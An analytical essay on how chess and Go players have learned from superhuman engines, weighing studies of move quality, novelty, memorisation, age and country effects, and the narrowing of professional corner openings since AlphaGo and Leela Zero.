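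Much of what humans still added seems to have moved from choosing moves to preparing for the game. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, thirty invited participants played one another using any hardware and programs they chose. Anson Williams and his three partners won, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala from the Philippines, who worked alone. One of the partners was a leading compiler of opening books and databases, according to Ang (2014) in *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*. Ang imagines a reader asking why anyone should watch people with computers play on for over 100 moves "hoping for a mouseslip".

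Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, gives people the most time to contribute. The International Correspondence Chess Federation does not forbid engines, although Regan notes that even finalists in its championships saw their use as something of a grey area. Players can spend the time comparing engines and running long searches from positions an engine has dismissed. They can also look for openings that cause trouble much later, as ZackS did with the attacking move they took from a correspondence game. But if both sides have an engine that can hold any level position, the game will be drawn however well the humans choose. The results are then almost no evidence of who contributed more, and a player can win only by reaching a position that the opponent's engine misevaluates.

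Simple arithmetic shows why overruling a better engine becomes riskier. Suppose the engine's move is wrong in a share *e* of positions. The human finds the right move in a share *h* of those, and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the engine's good moves. Then

change in the share of right moves = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the engine is wrong in 10 positions out of 100, and the human corrects 30 per cent of these errors but spoils 2 per cent of the good moves, the team gains 3 right moves and loses 1.8. If a later engine is wrong in only 1 position out of 100, the same human gains 0.3 and loses about 2. To break even, the human could spoil about one good move in 30 with the first engine, but only about one in 330 with the second. The later engine's remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, so the human would correct a smaller share of them and would have to spoil even fewer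 good moves to break even.

Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that as engines' lead over humans grows, the useful human work shifts to choosing, configuring and supervising the engines. Few researchers have measured this shift with recent engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven of them evaluate whether humans and AI complement each other.

Shoresh and Loewenstein came closest to isolating the human's contribution, but they used a simulated human. They paired Maia, a neural network that imitates human players and is rated about 1900, with versions of Leela Chess Zero playing without search. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, and a score of 1 would mean winning every game. In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong.

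| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Manager that simulated the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The trained network was a better manager than Stockfish. At its deepest setting, Stockfish would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, but it added only about 0.10 to Maia's score when it chose between Maia's and Leela's suggestions. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela would play it. The trained network did not see the suggested moves and had learned only in which positions each partner tended to do well, which resembles ZackS's knowledge of their engines' habits.

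Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with stronger versions of Leela. Stockfish and a newly trained network both still beat Leela alone when the gap in strength between the two partners was smallest. Neither did at the two larger gaps, even though these versions of Leela also played without search and were therefore weaker than a full engine.

The manager that simulated the rest of the game continued to outperform Leela. It rarely chose Maia's move, so most of the benefit must have come from a few important decisions. It could find these because it had access to the opponent's program and could work out the replies in advance. A human player would have to recognise the same positions without that help.

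## Move quality and novelty in professional Go, 1950 to 2021

Go professionals had far less warning than chess players. The programs they knew before 2016 were well below their level. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became the most famous of the match. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human choosing that move. It surprised Lee and the commentators, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* still treats it as the standard example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

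Lee said after the match that he had begun to wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and that he needed to study Go more. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five private games to AlphaGo some months earlier. He said they had changed how he saw the game, and his world ranking rose sharply afterwards, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. Neither man sounds like an expert who discounts algorithms, but two losing players are a small sample.

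### Scoring 5.8 million decisions

Shin and colleagues tried to find out whether professionals as a group had improved. They took the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021 from Games of Go on Disk, a commercial collection of game records. From KataGo's win rates for these moves they calculated the

Decision Quality Index = 100 − win-rate loss.

In the earlier example, moves A, B and C have win rates of 54, 53 and 41 per cent, so they score 100, 99 and 87. A score of 99 means that the move's win rate is one percentage point below the best move's, not that the player is likely to win.

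Their second measure concerns the novel move, the first move in a game that makes its sequence of moves unlike any earlier recorded game:

Novelty Index = 60 − number of the novel move.

If the first nine moves of a game repeat an earlier game and the tenth doesn't, the novel move is move 10 and the index is 50. If the novel move is move 20, the index is 40. Only the first new move in a game counts as novel, even though later moves also extend a new sequence. The index therefore measures how early a game departs from all previous ones, not how original the players' ideas are.

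### A flat trend and a sudden rise

Shin and colleagues estimated how move quality in each year differed from 1950, adjusting for who was playing and using the median quality of each player's moves that year. About 40 per cent of all moves match KataGo's, so the median move is close to the engine's choice and the resulting graph shows little about serious mistakes.

The graph is nearly flat for 66 years and then climbs steeply. ZME Science gives the yearly values as roughly −0.2 to 0.2 before 2016 and above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These values are differences in percentage points. The index itself is well above 90 for a typical professional move.

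The long flat stretch surprised the researchers, who had expected more progress before engines. Quality in the first ten moves is a small exception, as it seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings without being able to tell how good these were, and then given them up.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes a reply for White that had become popular by 1996 and had a respectable record of wins. That year Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. He may well have been right, but people could check his opinion only against other people's opinions and the results of whole games.

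The flat trend may also hide some real improvement. White's compensation for moving second was 4.5 points for part of this period, then 5.5, and later 6.5 or more. If KataGo scored the older games under their own rules, Black started with a clear advantage, and a given mistake reduced the win rate less than it would in an even game. Players would then have had to improve just to keep the index constant. This problem affects comparisons across decades much more than the rise after 2016, because the compensation had mostly stopped changing by then.

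The band around the line in the graph is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average for each year. Many people misread it as the range from the weakest player to the strongest, and wrongly conclude that within a few years the weakest professionals were playing better than the strongest of the past.

The band around a group's average is much narrower than the spread of individual players. Suppose the average quality of individual players has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a study measures 400 of them. The standard error of the group's average is then 1 ÷ √400 = 0.05 points, so the band extends only about 0.1 points either side. If everyone improves by 0.7 points, the new band lies far above the old one. Yet about a quarter of the earlier players would still be better than the new average, assuming a normal distribution.

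Novelty rose at about the same time. The Novelty Index had tended to fall over the decades, because a growing record contains more sequences for a new game to repeat. After 2016 and 2017 it jumped, meaning that games were departing from previously recorded sequences earlier. ZME Science reports that the share of games with novel strategies rose from 63 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2018. Since 99 per cent of games become novel by move 21, these figures presumably measure novelty by an earlier move.

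### How much novel moves contributed

The paper's title claims that engines can improve human decisions "by increasing novelty". The evidence for this is a regression on all 5,857,513 decisions:

index of a move = *β₁* × after + *β₂* × novel + *β₃* × after × novel + move-number effect + player effect + error.

Here "after" is 1 for moves played after the arrival of superhuman engines and 0 for earlier ones, and "novel" is 1 for the novel move of each game and 0 for all others. The move-number effect ensures that the comparison is between moves at the same stage of the game. The estimates are *β₁* = 0.598, *β₂* = −0.608 and *β₃* = 0.515. Adding them up gives the quality of each kind of move relative to an ordinary move from before engines:

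| | Ordinary move | Novel move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before engines | 0 | −0.608 | −0.608 |
| After engines | +0.598 | +0.505 | −0.093 |
| Improvement | 0.598 | 1.113 | 0.515 |

Before engines, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than known ones. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved nearly twice as much. Scientific American reported that after AlphaGo's victories novel moves contributed more to decision quality than known ones. This is true of the increase in quality, per move, but novel moves were still slightly worse than known ones.

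Novel moves are also rare, at one among the 60 from each game. They therefore account for about (1 × 1.113) ÷ (1 × 1.113 + 59 × 0.598), or 3 per cent, of the total improvement, and moves classed as ordinary in the regression account for the rest. Novelty could have mattered more than this, because the regression doesn't measure whether a good novel move leads to positions in which the next moves are also better.

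The overall gain is easier to judge over a whole opening. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points of win rate against an opponent who hasn't improved. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a critical essay by a competitive Go player, provides figures that help convert this into territory. On the writer's computer, White's win rate on an empty board is 60 per cent with 7.5 points of compensation and 44 per cent with 6.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 points of win rate in a level game, and the whole gain over 60 moves is little more than one point on the board. That can decide a close game between professionals, but it doesn't make them dramatically stronger.

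### Did players simply memorise engine moves?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players could have produced both trends by memorising engine moves without understanding them, and concluded that memorisation could not fully explain either trend.

In the first test, the researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, leaving about 60 per cent. The quality of these remaining moves also rose after 2016. The researchers argue that if players had only been copying the engine's best moves, their other moves should not have improved.

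This does not quite follow, because copying the engine changes which moves still differ from it. Suppose that, before engines, a player departs from the engine's choice in ten positions, losing 1 point in five of them and 5 points in the other five, an average of 3. The player then memorises the right move for three of the 5-point positions. Seven departures remain, with an average loss of (5 × 1 + 2 × 5) ÷ 7, or about 2.1. The moves that differ from the engine's now look better, although the player hasn't improved any of them. If players mainly memorised corrections to their worst opening mistakes, as seems sensible, the test would give the result that Shin and colleagues found.

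The engine also displays several good moves at once. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* points out that early in the game there are nearly always more than ten moves that engines and humans rate about equally, and that strong players know most of these preferences. A player who has memorised move B (53 per cent) from the example is copying an engine, but the test counts B as the player's own choice.

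More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 almost every game has departed from all earlier recorded games. Shin and colleagues reasoned that players could not have memorised the best moves for new positions, so better moves after this point would have to come from better judgement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 did rise.

The essay's main objection is that Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences in a corner, rather than whole boards. In the early game, the corners hardly affect one another. One of the writer's own practice games stopped matching any game in a database of 80,000 at move 7, yet every move up to move 36 was one that the player had memorised for that part of the board.

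This objection seems right, and it also undermines the interpretation of novelty. If players know five sequences for each corner, they can combine them in 5⁴ = 625 ways, even before varying the order. Learning one more per corner from an engine raises the number to 6⁴ = 1,296. A player who memorised a few new corner sequences and used them mechanically would therefore produce many boards that nobody had seen before, and the Novelty Index would rise.

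In another test, the researchers examined a player's reply just after the opponent first departed from a series of engine moves. If both had memorised the same line, the departure should have left the player without a prepared answer. These replies also improved. But the opponent's move may be one that KataGo ranks only slightly below its first choice and that every professional has studied. The player may well have memorised the reply to such a move too.

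Novel moves that differed from the engine's choice also came earlier in the game after 2016. Shin and colleagues then had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, dated as if from just before superhuman engines arrived, so that any opening players had copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed when these moves were included.

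At 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves are only about 10,000 games, a tiny sample of the openings that players could see while studying. Players can also enter a position of their own, look at the engine's suggested moves, and use them in another game where the other corners are arranged differently. Adding complete engine games to the record would not detect this kind of copying.

The tests therefore make it unlikely that professionals were reproducing whole openings from engine games, but they do little to rule out local memorisation. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that the gap between professionals and the engine narrowed in the first 50 moves but not noticeably between moves 51 and 140, which also fits local memorisation. Because of this finding, the later paper analyses only the first 60 moves.

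In *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, Gao, Zhang and Li (2022) found a similar pattern in 98,525 games from another database. The rate at which professionals' moves matched KataGo's rose significantly after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game and much more slowly in later moves. They describe this as professionals imitating the engine's preferred moves, which they say is harder after the opening.

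Either imitation or learning from feedback could explain this pattern. Players who learn from feedback should gain most from an engine in the opening, where their old feedback was worst and they had the most room to improve. Imitation should also produce progress early in the game, because corner sequences are easy to memorise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to find positions that were new locally as well as on the whole board, and check whether players' moves had improved there too.

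Even if memorisation explained everything, the result would still be evidence that professionals did not dismiss engine advice across the board. Their corner sequences came from centuries of play, and to memorise an engine's replacements they had to accept that the old ones were worse. Win-rate loss can't show whether they accepted the right replacements and rejected the wrong ones.

### An engine as the judge

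A related objection applies to the whole rise in quality, because players studied with engines and an engine then graded their moves. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but engines rate one of them 1 point higher. Players who chose each move half the time would have an average measured loss of 0.5 points. If they switched entirely to the higher-rated move, that loss would fall to zero, although they would be playing no better. This false gain is almost as large as the measured gain of about 0.6 points. Averaging over millions of moves removes random errors in KataGo's estimates, but not a bias it shares with the engines the players used.

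This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since nearly every decision would have to be a choice of that kind. The measure also has some independent support. Gao and colleagues found that higher-rated players lose less per move, both in win rate and in points of territory. Ratings come from results against other people, so a smaller loss by KataGo's standards goes with winning more games. But this doesn't prove that the recent rise means the same thing, because players can learn to make moves that KataGo rates highly without acquiring all the other abilities that used to go with such moves.

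Gao and colleagues also report that average losses fell after AlphaGo, whether measured in win rate or territory. The improvement is therefore less likely to be an effect of the win-rate scale, on which the same mistake produces a larger loss in a close game. But they also used KataGo to evaluate moves, and two large databases of professional games from the same 70 years must contain many of the same games, so their result provides limited independent evidence.

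Judging moves independently of the engines' preferences would require knowing what perfect play is. A program can find the perfect solution for one type of endgame puzzle, and Husna and Müller (2024) used it in *Analysing KataGo* to compare KataGo with perfect play. Nobody has a similar program for a full-size board with 30 stones on it. Tournament results cannot show how close a move is to perfect play either, because they only compare players with one another.

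### What caused the rise

Shin and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in their title. They write that engines "may have" led players to explore novel moves, which "in turn may have" improved their decisions, and they leave open whether either step is causal. A simpler possibility is that novelty and quality both rose because professionals adopted new and better corner moves from engines. Their games would then differ from all earlier recorded games sooner, and their move quality scores would rise, without one change causing the other.

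Engines may also encourage players to try ideas of their own. In *AI makes humans better*, a forum discussion of the study started by the amateur Knotwilg, another amateur, jeromie, argued that a player who tries a new move and loses can now find out whether the move was bad or the mistake came later. Before engines, a loss would have counted against the idea either way. Players can also test an idea in private many times before risking it in a tournament. Better feedback could therefore lead to more novelty, but this argument comes from amateurs reflecting on their own games, and nobody in the discussion had tested it on professionals.

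Any novelty that engines brought was spread unevenly over the opening. Beheim, using the same collection of games up to 2024, found only a modest and short-lived change in the distribution of the first few moves.

Engines are a more likely cause of the rise in quality than novelty is. Quality barely moved for 66 years and then rose within about two years, just as engines much stronger than any professional appeared and became public. Slower changes can't easily explain this, since professionals had been getting younger for decades and the internet had connected them since the 1990s. Because the analysis adjusts for individual players, it is also unlikely that quality rose simply because a new generation replaced a weaker one.

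But the 2023 paper only compares earlier moves with later ones. It has no comparison group of professionals without engines in the same years, so it can't rule out some other change after 2016, such as players studying harder because the match had shaken their confidence. A review, *Computers and chess masters*, mentions a separate study by Shin and colleagues that included such a group, Korean professionals who had no access to engines during army service. They did not improve significantly, while their colleagues with access did.

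## What Go professionals learned once engines were public

Professionals could replay AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but they could not run a superhuman engine themselves until 2017. If replaying a stronger player's games was enough to learn from them, professionals should have improved soon after the match against Lee Sedol. If they also needed to see what would have happened after other moves, most of the improvement should have come after engines became public.

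Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, when Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his program Leela with methods like AlphaGo's. Leela Zero followed in October 2017. It learned from the rules alone by playing against itself on volunteers' computers, and the South Korean national team trained with it. Professionals, the national team and television commentators now use KataGo (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*). The American computer scientist David Wu developed it (International Business Times, *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*).

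### A study session

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, has studied with engines since 2017. He has described his routine in several interviews, and his accounts are fairly consistent.

Every morning he opens KataGo and looks for the blue spot that marks the engine's first choice, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). In a 2019 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, he said he looks at the suggested moves and then reviews other positions. He also uses the engine to predict opponents' early moves. When he reviews a finished game, he uses the win rate after each move to see where he went wrong. He calls a fall from 60 to 40 per cent an error and a fall from 80 to 20 per cent a critical mistake.

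In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, a player who chose C sees only that it lost 13 points. But he can replay C, look at the opponent's strongest reply, try his own best answer and check the win rate again. After a few attempts he may find the reply that makes C bad. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* describes how players who disagree with the engine test their own ideas this way using Lizzie, a program that displays Leela Zero's analysis.

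Shin Jin-seo rearranges the stones on the screen for the same purpose. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says. Before engines, he and his colleagues replayed their games together and debated which moves were mistakes, but in 2021 he said these discussions had become almost meaningless. He seems to accept the engine's evaluation of which move is better and focus on finding the reason. None of these accounts describes him finding a mistake by the engine.

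According to a magazine feature quoted by towforce (2026) in *Article*, even Shin Jin-seo and Kim, another top player, do not understand all of the engine's moves. Lee Sedol says in the same feature that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's first choice 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent for professionals, according to Live in the Future's *Labor & AI*. Even Shin, who is nicknamed "Shintelligence", therefore plays a different move more than six times in ten, though many of those moves may be nearly as good.

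### Watching AlphaGo, then running Leela Zero

In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim compared the period when professionals had only AlphaGo's games with when they had their own engines. They collected 1.3 million moves played by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero to calculate win-rate loss, which they call the Human-AI Gap.

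Between AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, the average loss in the first 50 moves was barely lower than before the match. It fell markedly after Leela Zero's release. Monthly estimates that adjust for who was playing show the same pattern.

Players had plenty of AlphaGo's moves to study during those 19 months. It won 64 more games against leading players, and in May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Professionals argued heatedly about why it had chosen certain moves, but the records could not settle these arguments because they contain only the moves that were played. A strange move may work only because the obvious reply fails, and a strong opponent will avoid that reply. The variation that explains the move is then missing from the record, but a player with an engine can find it in seconds.

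Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned from the engine's reasoning process (its candidate moves, expected continuations and win rates) rather than from its actions alone. This is plausible, but engines also gave professionals far more moves to copy. Leela Zero could show a player the best move in any position, including positions from his own games, while AlphaGo's published games covered only a few of those positions. A player who ignored the win rates and continuations and memorised Leela Zero's first choices would still have learned more than he could from AlphaGo's games. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give some players unlimited engine moves without any analysis.

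The timing is also less clear than the two dates make it look, because Leela was available for the last eight months of the researchers' AlphaGo period. Either Leela helped little, or professionals needed time to get used to it.

### Players in military service

The same paper includes a comparison with professionals who had little chance to use engines. South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months while they are young. Players in service live on a base, get short leave about every other month and play in at most one tournament a month. They have neither the time nor the powerful computer that studying with an engine requires. Shin, Kim and Kim took players who were in service when engines became available, and who went without them for at least six months, as the group without access. They estimated

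win-rate loss of player *i* in month *t* = player effect + month effect + *β* × (access × after) + error.

If engines help, players with access should improve more than those in service, and *β* should be negative. The estimate is −0.278 points (standard error 0.094) for the period after October 2017, and −0.076 (standard error 0.133) for the period between AlphaGo's match and that date.

This is good evidence that public engines helped, but weak evidence that AlphaGo's games did not help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the earlier period, about −0.34 to +0.19, includes an effect as large as the later one.

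Military service could also make players worse for reasons unrelated to engines. To check this, the researchers compared players who served in 2015 with those who did not, using only games from before AlphaGo's match. Service made no significant difference to move quality (0.081 points, standard error 0.090).

The check does not isolate the effect of a player's own study with an engine. Move quality was flat in 2015, so a player who spent that year in military service missed very little. A player who served two or three years later missed the engine, his colleagues' discussions of its moves, and many games against opponents who played them. The comparison therefore shows what players gained from being in a profession that had engines, which may be more than they gained from their own study.

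### The first thirty moves

Choi and colleagues studied more players over a shorter part of the game, the first 30 moves. Their data covered 749,190 moves from 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019 by 1,241 professionals from several countries. They evaluated every position with a May 2020 version of Leela Zero, which took about three months. They then averaged each player's loss over their 15 moves in each game and compared games before and after Leela's February 2017 update, adjusting for both players.

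The table's middle column gives the average per player and game before the update. For the last two rows, that average is calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| First 30 moves | Before | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win-rate loss per move, in points | 2.47 | −0.756 | −30.5% |
| Errors (drops of 10 points or more) | about 0.16 | −0.055 | −33.7% |
| Largest single drop, in points | about 6.5 | −1.43 | −21.9% |

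Players had made an error in roughly one opening out of six, and afterwards they made one in roughly nine.

Judging by the figures in Choi and colleagues' study, players improved mostly by making slightly better moves throughout the opening, although the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to fewer errors and smaller critical mistakes. An improvement of 0.756 points on each of 15 moves adds up to about 11 points per game. Avoiding 0.055 errors accounts for less than 1 of those points, even if each error loses 15, and the smaller worst mistake accounts for 1.4 at most. Such small gains per move could partly reflect a shared bias, because the study measured move quality with Leela Zero, the engine with which many of these players had trained.

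A cheating case helps show how large the improvement is. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game and later confessed. Her average loss over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*. In Choi and colleagues' data, professionals' average loss fell from 2.47 to about 1.7 without any help during the game. By this rough comparison, professionals learned about half of what a player gains by using an engine during a game.

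The improvement was gradual. When Choi and colleagues allow for a trend, their estimates imply a gain of about 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017 and 1.3 points by the end of 2019. Players evidently kept learning from engines after the first few months.

After the update, players' moves also matched the engine's first suggestion more often, and were more often among its top three and top five. Choi and colleagues see this as confirmation that engines caused the improvement, since players could not consult them during games.

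On average, the change in younger players' moves looks more like imitation of the engine than careful selection among its suggestions. Among players under 27, the share of moves that matched the engine's first suggestion rose by 3.1 percentage points more than among older players, while the share within its top five rose by only 1.8 points more. The share ranked second to fifth must therefore have fallen by 1.3 points relative to older players. That share would more likely have risen if younger players had often passed over the first suggestion for a nearly equal move that suited them better. They may still have chosen carefully and usually found the first suggestion playable.

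### Age and country

Choi and colleagues had no record of who used an engine or for how long, and they write that every group of players had some exposure. They therefore compared groups that had probably used engines more with groups that had probably used them less.

The researchers expected younger players to be more open to engines and better at using them. Before Leela's update, players under 27 and older players made about equally good moves. Afterwards, the younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older players, depending on how the analysis adjusts for individual players. When they split the players into three age groups, the youngest improved most and the oldest least.

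Games between two younger players improved most, and games between two older players least. Choi and colleagues take this as further evidence of learning, because a game between two players who have studied with engines most resembles what they have studied. Memorisation could also explain the pattern, since two players who know the same sequence can follow it for longer. In a 2026 game against KataGo, for instance, Shin Jin-seo played a known engine sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

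*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the comparison by country in detail. The comparison treats Japan as the country with less exposure. AlphaGo played its public matches in South Korea and China, and Japanese people searched for it on Google far less often. An expert the researchers interviewed said that people in Japan regard Go as an art form. Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players, again with no clear difference beforehand.

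Public search interest is a poor measure of what professionals did at home, and Google is blocked in mainland China. The country comparison covers only three countries, so any other change in how Japanese professionals trained after 2017 could produce the same result. In the age comparison, a player who was 18 in 2015 could well have improved by 2019 without an engine. But neither comparison shows a gap opening before the update, and unrelated changes in both are unlikely to have begun at about the same time.

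The quarterly estimates also suggest that Leela Zero, or the time players had by then spent with engines, mattered more than Leela's February update. Younger players' extra gain averaged about 0.12 points in the last three quarters of 2017, and was between 0.21 and 0.35 in 2018, when Leela Zero was available throughout. The advantage of Chinese and South Korean players grew similarly. The small change that Shin, Kim and Kim found before October 2017 fits this pattern.

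Choi and colleagues argue that these comparisons underestimate the effect, since older and Japanese players also used engines. This is correct if engine use is the only reason the groups diverged. If younger players would have improved faster anyway, the age comparison could overestimate the effect.

### Stronger players, weaker players and Crazy Stone

Early chess computers mostly helped the players they could beat. Leela Zero is stronger than every Go professional, so all of them could benefit, and players at every level improved. The average loss fell by up to 44.8 per cent among the top tenth of players and by up to 49.3 per cent among the bottom fifth. The weaker players started with a larger average loss, so their improvement was also larger in points, and the gap between them and the stronger players narrowed.

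Choi and colleagues also looked at Crazy Stone, which predates the deep-learning engines, to test whether a weaker program would have helped as much. It came out in 2015 with a rating just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans. By the rating formula, a top professional would expect to lose to it about once in 30,000 games. Move quality did not improve after its release.

The researchers conclude that professionals benefited from superior advice rather than from more frequent practice. The result shows that releasing a Go program is not enough to improve professional play. But there is no evidence that professionals trained with Crazy Stone, and they had little reason to. An experiment in which they practised with it regularly and learned nothing would be much stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The result does suggest that professionals did not take up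 advice merely because it came from a computer. Selective users would behave this way, but professionals only had to notice that the program played badly.

### From better openings to more wins

Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. This result is valuable because it does not depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves. The players whose moves improved most by Leela Zero's standard also began to win more.

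After adjusting for individual players and their rankings, Choi and colleagues estimate an increase of 2.4 percentage points after the update. In their analysis, better opening moves explain only about 19 per cent of that increase. The rest could come from better play later in the game, which players may also have learned from engines. Age could also explain some of it, since the younger players were approaching their best years while some of the older ones were past theirs.

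The same analysis shows that an opening advantage adds little to a player's chance of winning against another human. A player who loses 1 percentage point less of win rate per move in the opening is 15 points better off after 15 moves. If both sides then played like engines, that advantage would produce 15 extra wins in 100 games, but in the data it was associated with only 2.6. Humans make larger mistakes later, and these decide many games regardless of the opening. By this estimate, the whole improvement of 0.756 points would give a player about 2 extra wins in 100 games against opponents who had not improved.

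Later moves improved less. In the final version of the study, younger players' extra gain falls from 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves to 0.050 over the first 180. The 180-move average includes the opening, so it doesn't directly show how much the later moves improved, but the 2021 version gives enough intermediate figures for a rough estimate.

| Moves | Extra gain of younger players, averaged from move 1 | Implied gain in the last 30 of these moves |
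|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.209 | 0.21 |
| 1–60 | 0.183 | 0.16 |
| 1–90 | 0.169 | 0.14 |
| 1–120 | 0.156 | 0.12 |

Up to move 120, younger players gained on older ones in every part of the game, including parts where memorised corner sequences are of little use. Beyond that the calculation becomes unreliable because many games have already ended. These gains seem to conflict with Shin, Kim and Kim's finding that average play did not improve noticeably between moves 51 and 140. Both can be true if younger players improved in the middle of the game while older ones declined, or if the Korean players in the 2020 paper developed differently from the rest. In the first case, age rather than engines would again be part of the explanation.

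The middle game changed less even though it had plenty of room for improvement. According to Shin, Kim and Kim, the average loss is small at the start, largest in the middle of the game and smaller again towards the end. They suggest that professionals may have found the middle game too complex to improve, partly because games differ so much from one another.

Choi and colleagues make a similar point in the 2021 version of their study. Someone who plays 100 practice games against an engine meets similar opening positions repeatedly, but sees most middle-game positions only once. Feedback on a position that never returns is useful only if the player can draw a general lesson from it, and the engine doesn't supply that lesson. Shin Jin-seo's habit of asking why the engine chose a move should therefore matter most in the middle game, where remembering the move itself is nearly useless.

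Some professionals believe they have learned such lessons. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match with KataGo, credited the result to ten years of training with engines. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin said before the match that openings and endgames had improved enormously thanks to AI, but that the middle game still decides who wins.

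## The replacement of standard corner openings in Go

A game of Go usually starts in the corners, where two edges of the board help a player enclose territory with few stones. Over centuries, players worked out hundreds of joseki, standard corner sequences that they considered fair to both sides. Professionals dropped the most popular ones within a few years of getting engines. Corner sequences are short and recur often, so they are the easiest part of an engine's play to copy.

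### An old joseki and a new one

Players name a point in the corner by its distance from the two nearest edges, so the 3-3 point lies on the third line from each edge. The two sequences below start with a black stone on the 4-4 point.

| Move | Old: approach and slide | New: early invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Black | 4-4 | 4-4 |
| 2. White | 6-3, approaching from outside | 3-3, invading underneath |
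| 3. Black | 3-6, replying on the other side | 4-3, blocking one side |
| 4. White | 4-2, sliding towards the corner | 3-4, extending the other way |
| 5. Black | 3-3, keeping the corner | 4-5, lengthening the wall |
| 6. White | 9-3 or 10-3, settling along the edge | 3-5, or a move elsewhere |

In the old sequence, Black keeps the corner and White gets a safe position on the side. In the new one, White takes the corner and Black gets a wall of stones that faces the rest of the board and helps in later fights.

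Players have long used this invasion, but they normally waited until other stones nearby had made the wall less useful. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) describes the earlier view of invading early as "a bad bargain". White, the invader, also used to exchange some moves on the second line (White 4-2, Black 5-2, White 3-2, Black 5-3), which made the corner safer but repaired the weak points in Black's wall. Engines usually omit this exchange, so the wall keeps its weaknesses and White can play elsewhere sooner. Without the exchange, engines rate the early invasion about as highly as the older moves.

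### From 200 patterns to 20

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast professionals changed their corner play, using 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a standard pattern as the first eight moves in one quarter of the board, with the players alternating. The study calculated each pattern's share of all patterns played each year and compared the years before and after Leela's public release in February 2017.

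The most common corner pattern of the engine era rose from a share of about 0 per cent before 2017 to 18.7 per cent shortly afterwards. Professionals had rarely played four of that era's five most common patterns before engines, and the five patterns they had favoured most until then quickly went out of use.

Play also became much more uniform. The four most common patterns together had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent. Choi and colleagues also report the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

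*H* = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + *s₃*² + …

*H* is the chance that two corners picked at random show the same pattern. It would be 1 if all players used a single pattern, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if they used ten patterns equally often. Among professionals, *H* rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the variety in their corners fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

The leading pattern alone accounts for a large part of this rise, because 0.187² is 0.035. If its share and the index peaked in the same year, the remaining patterns were about as varied as 45 equally common ones. That is still far below 200, so professionals did more than add one fashionable sequence to their old repertoire.

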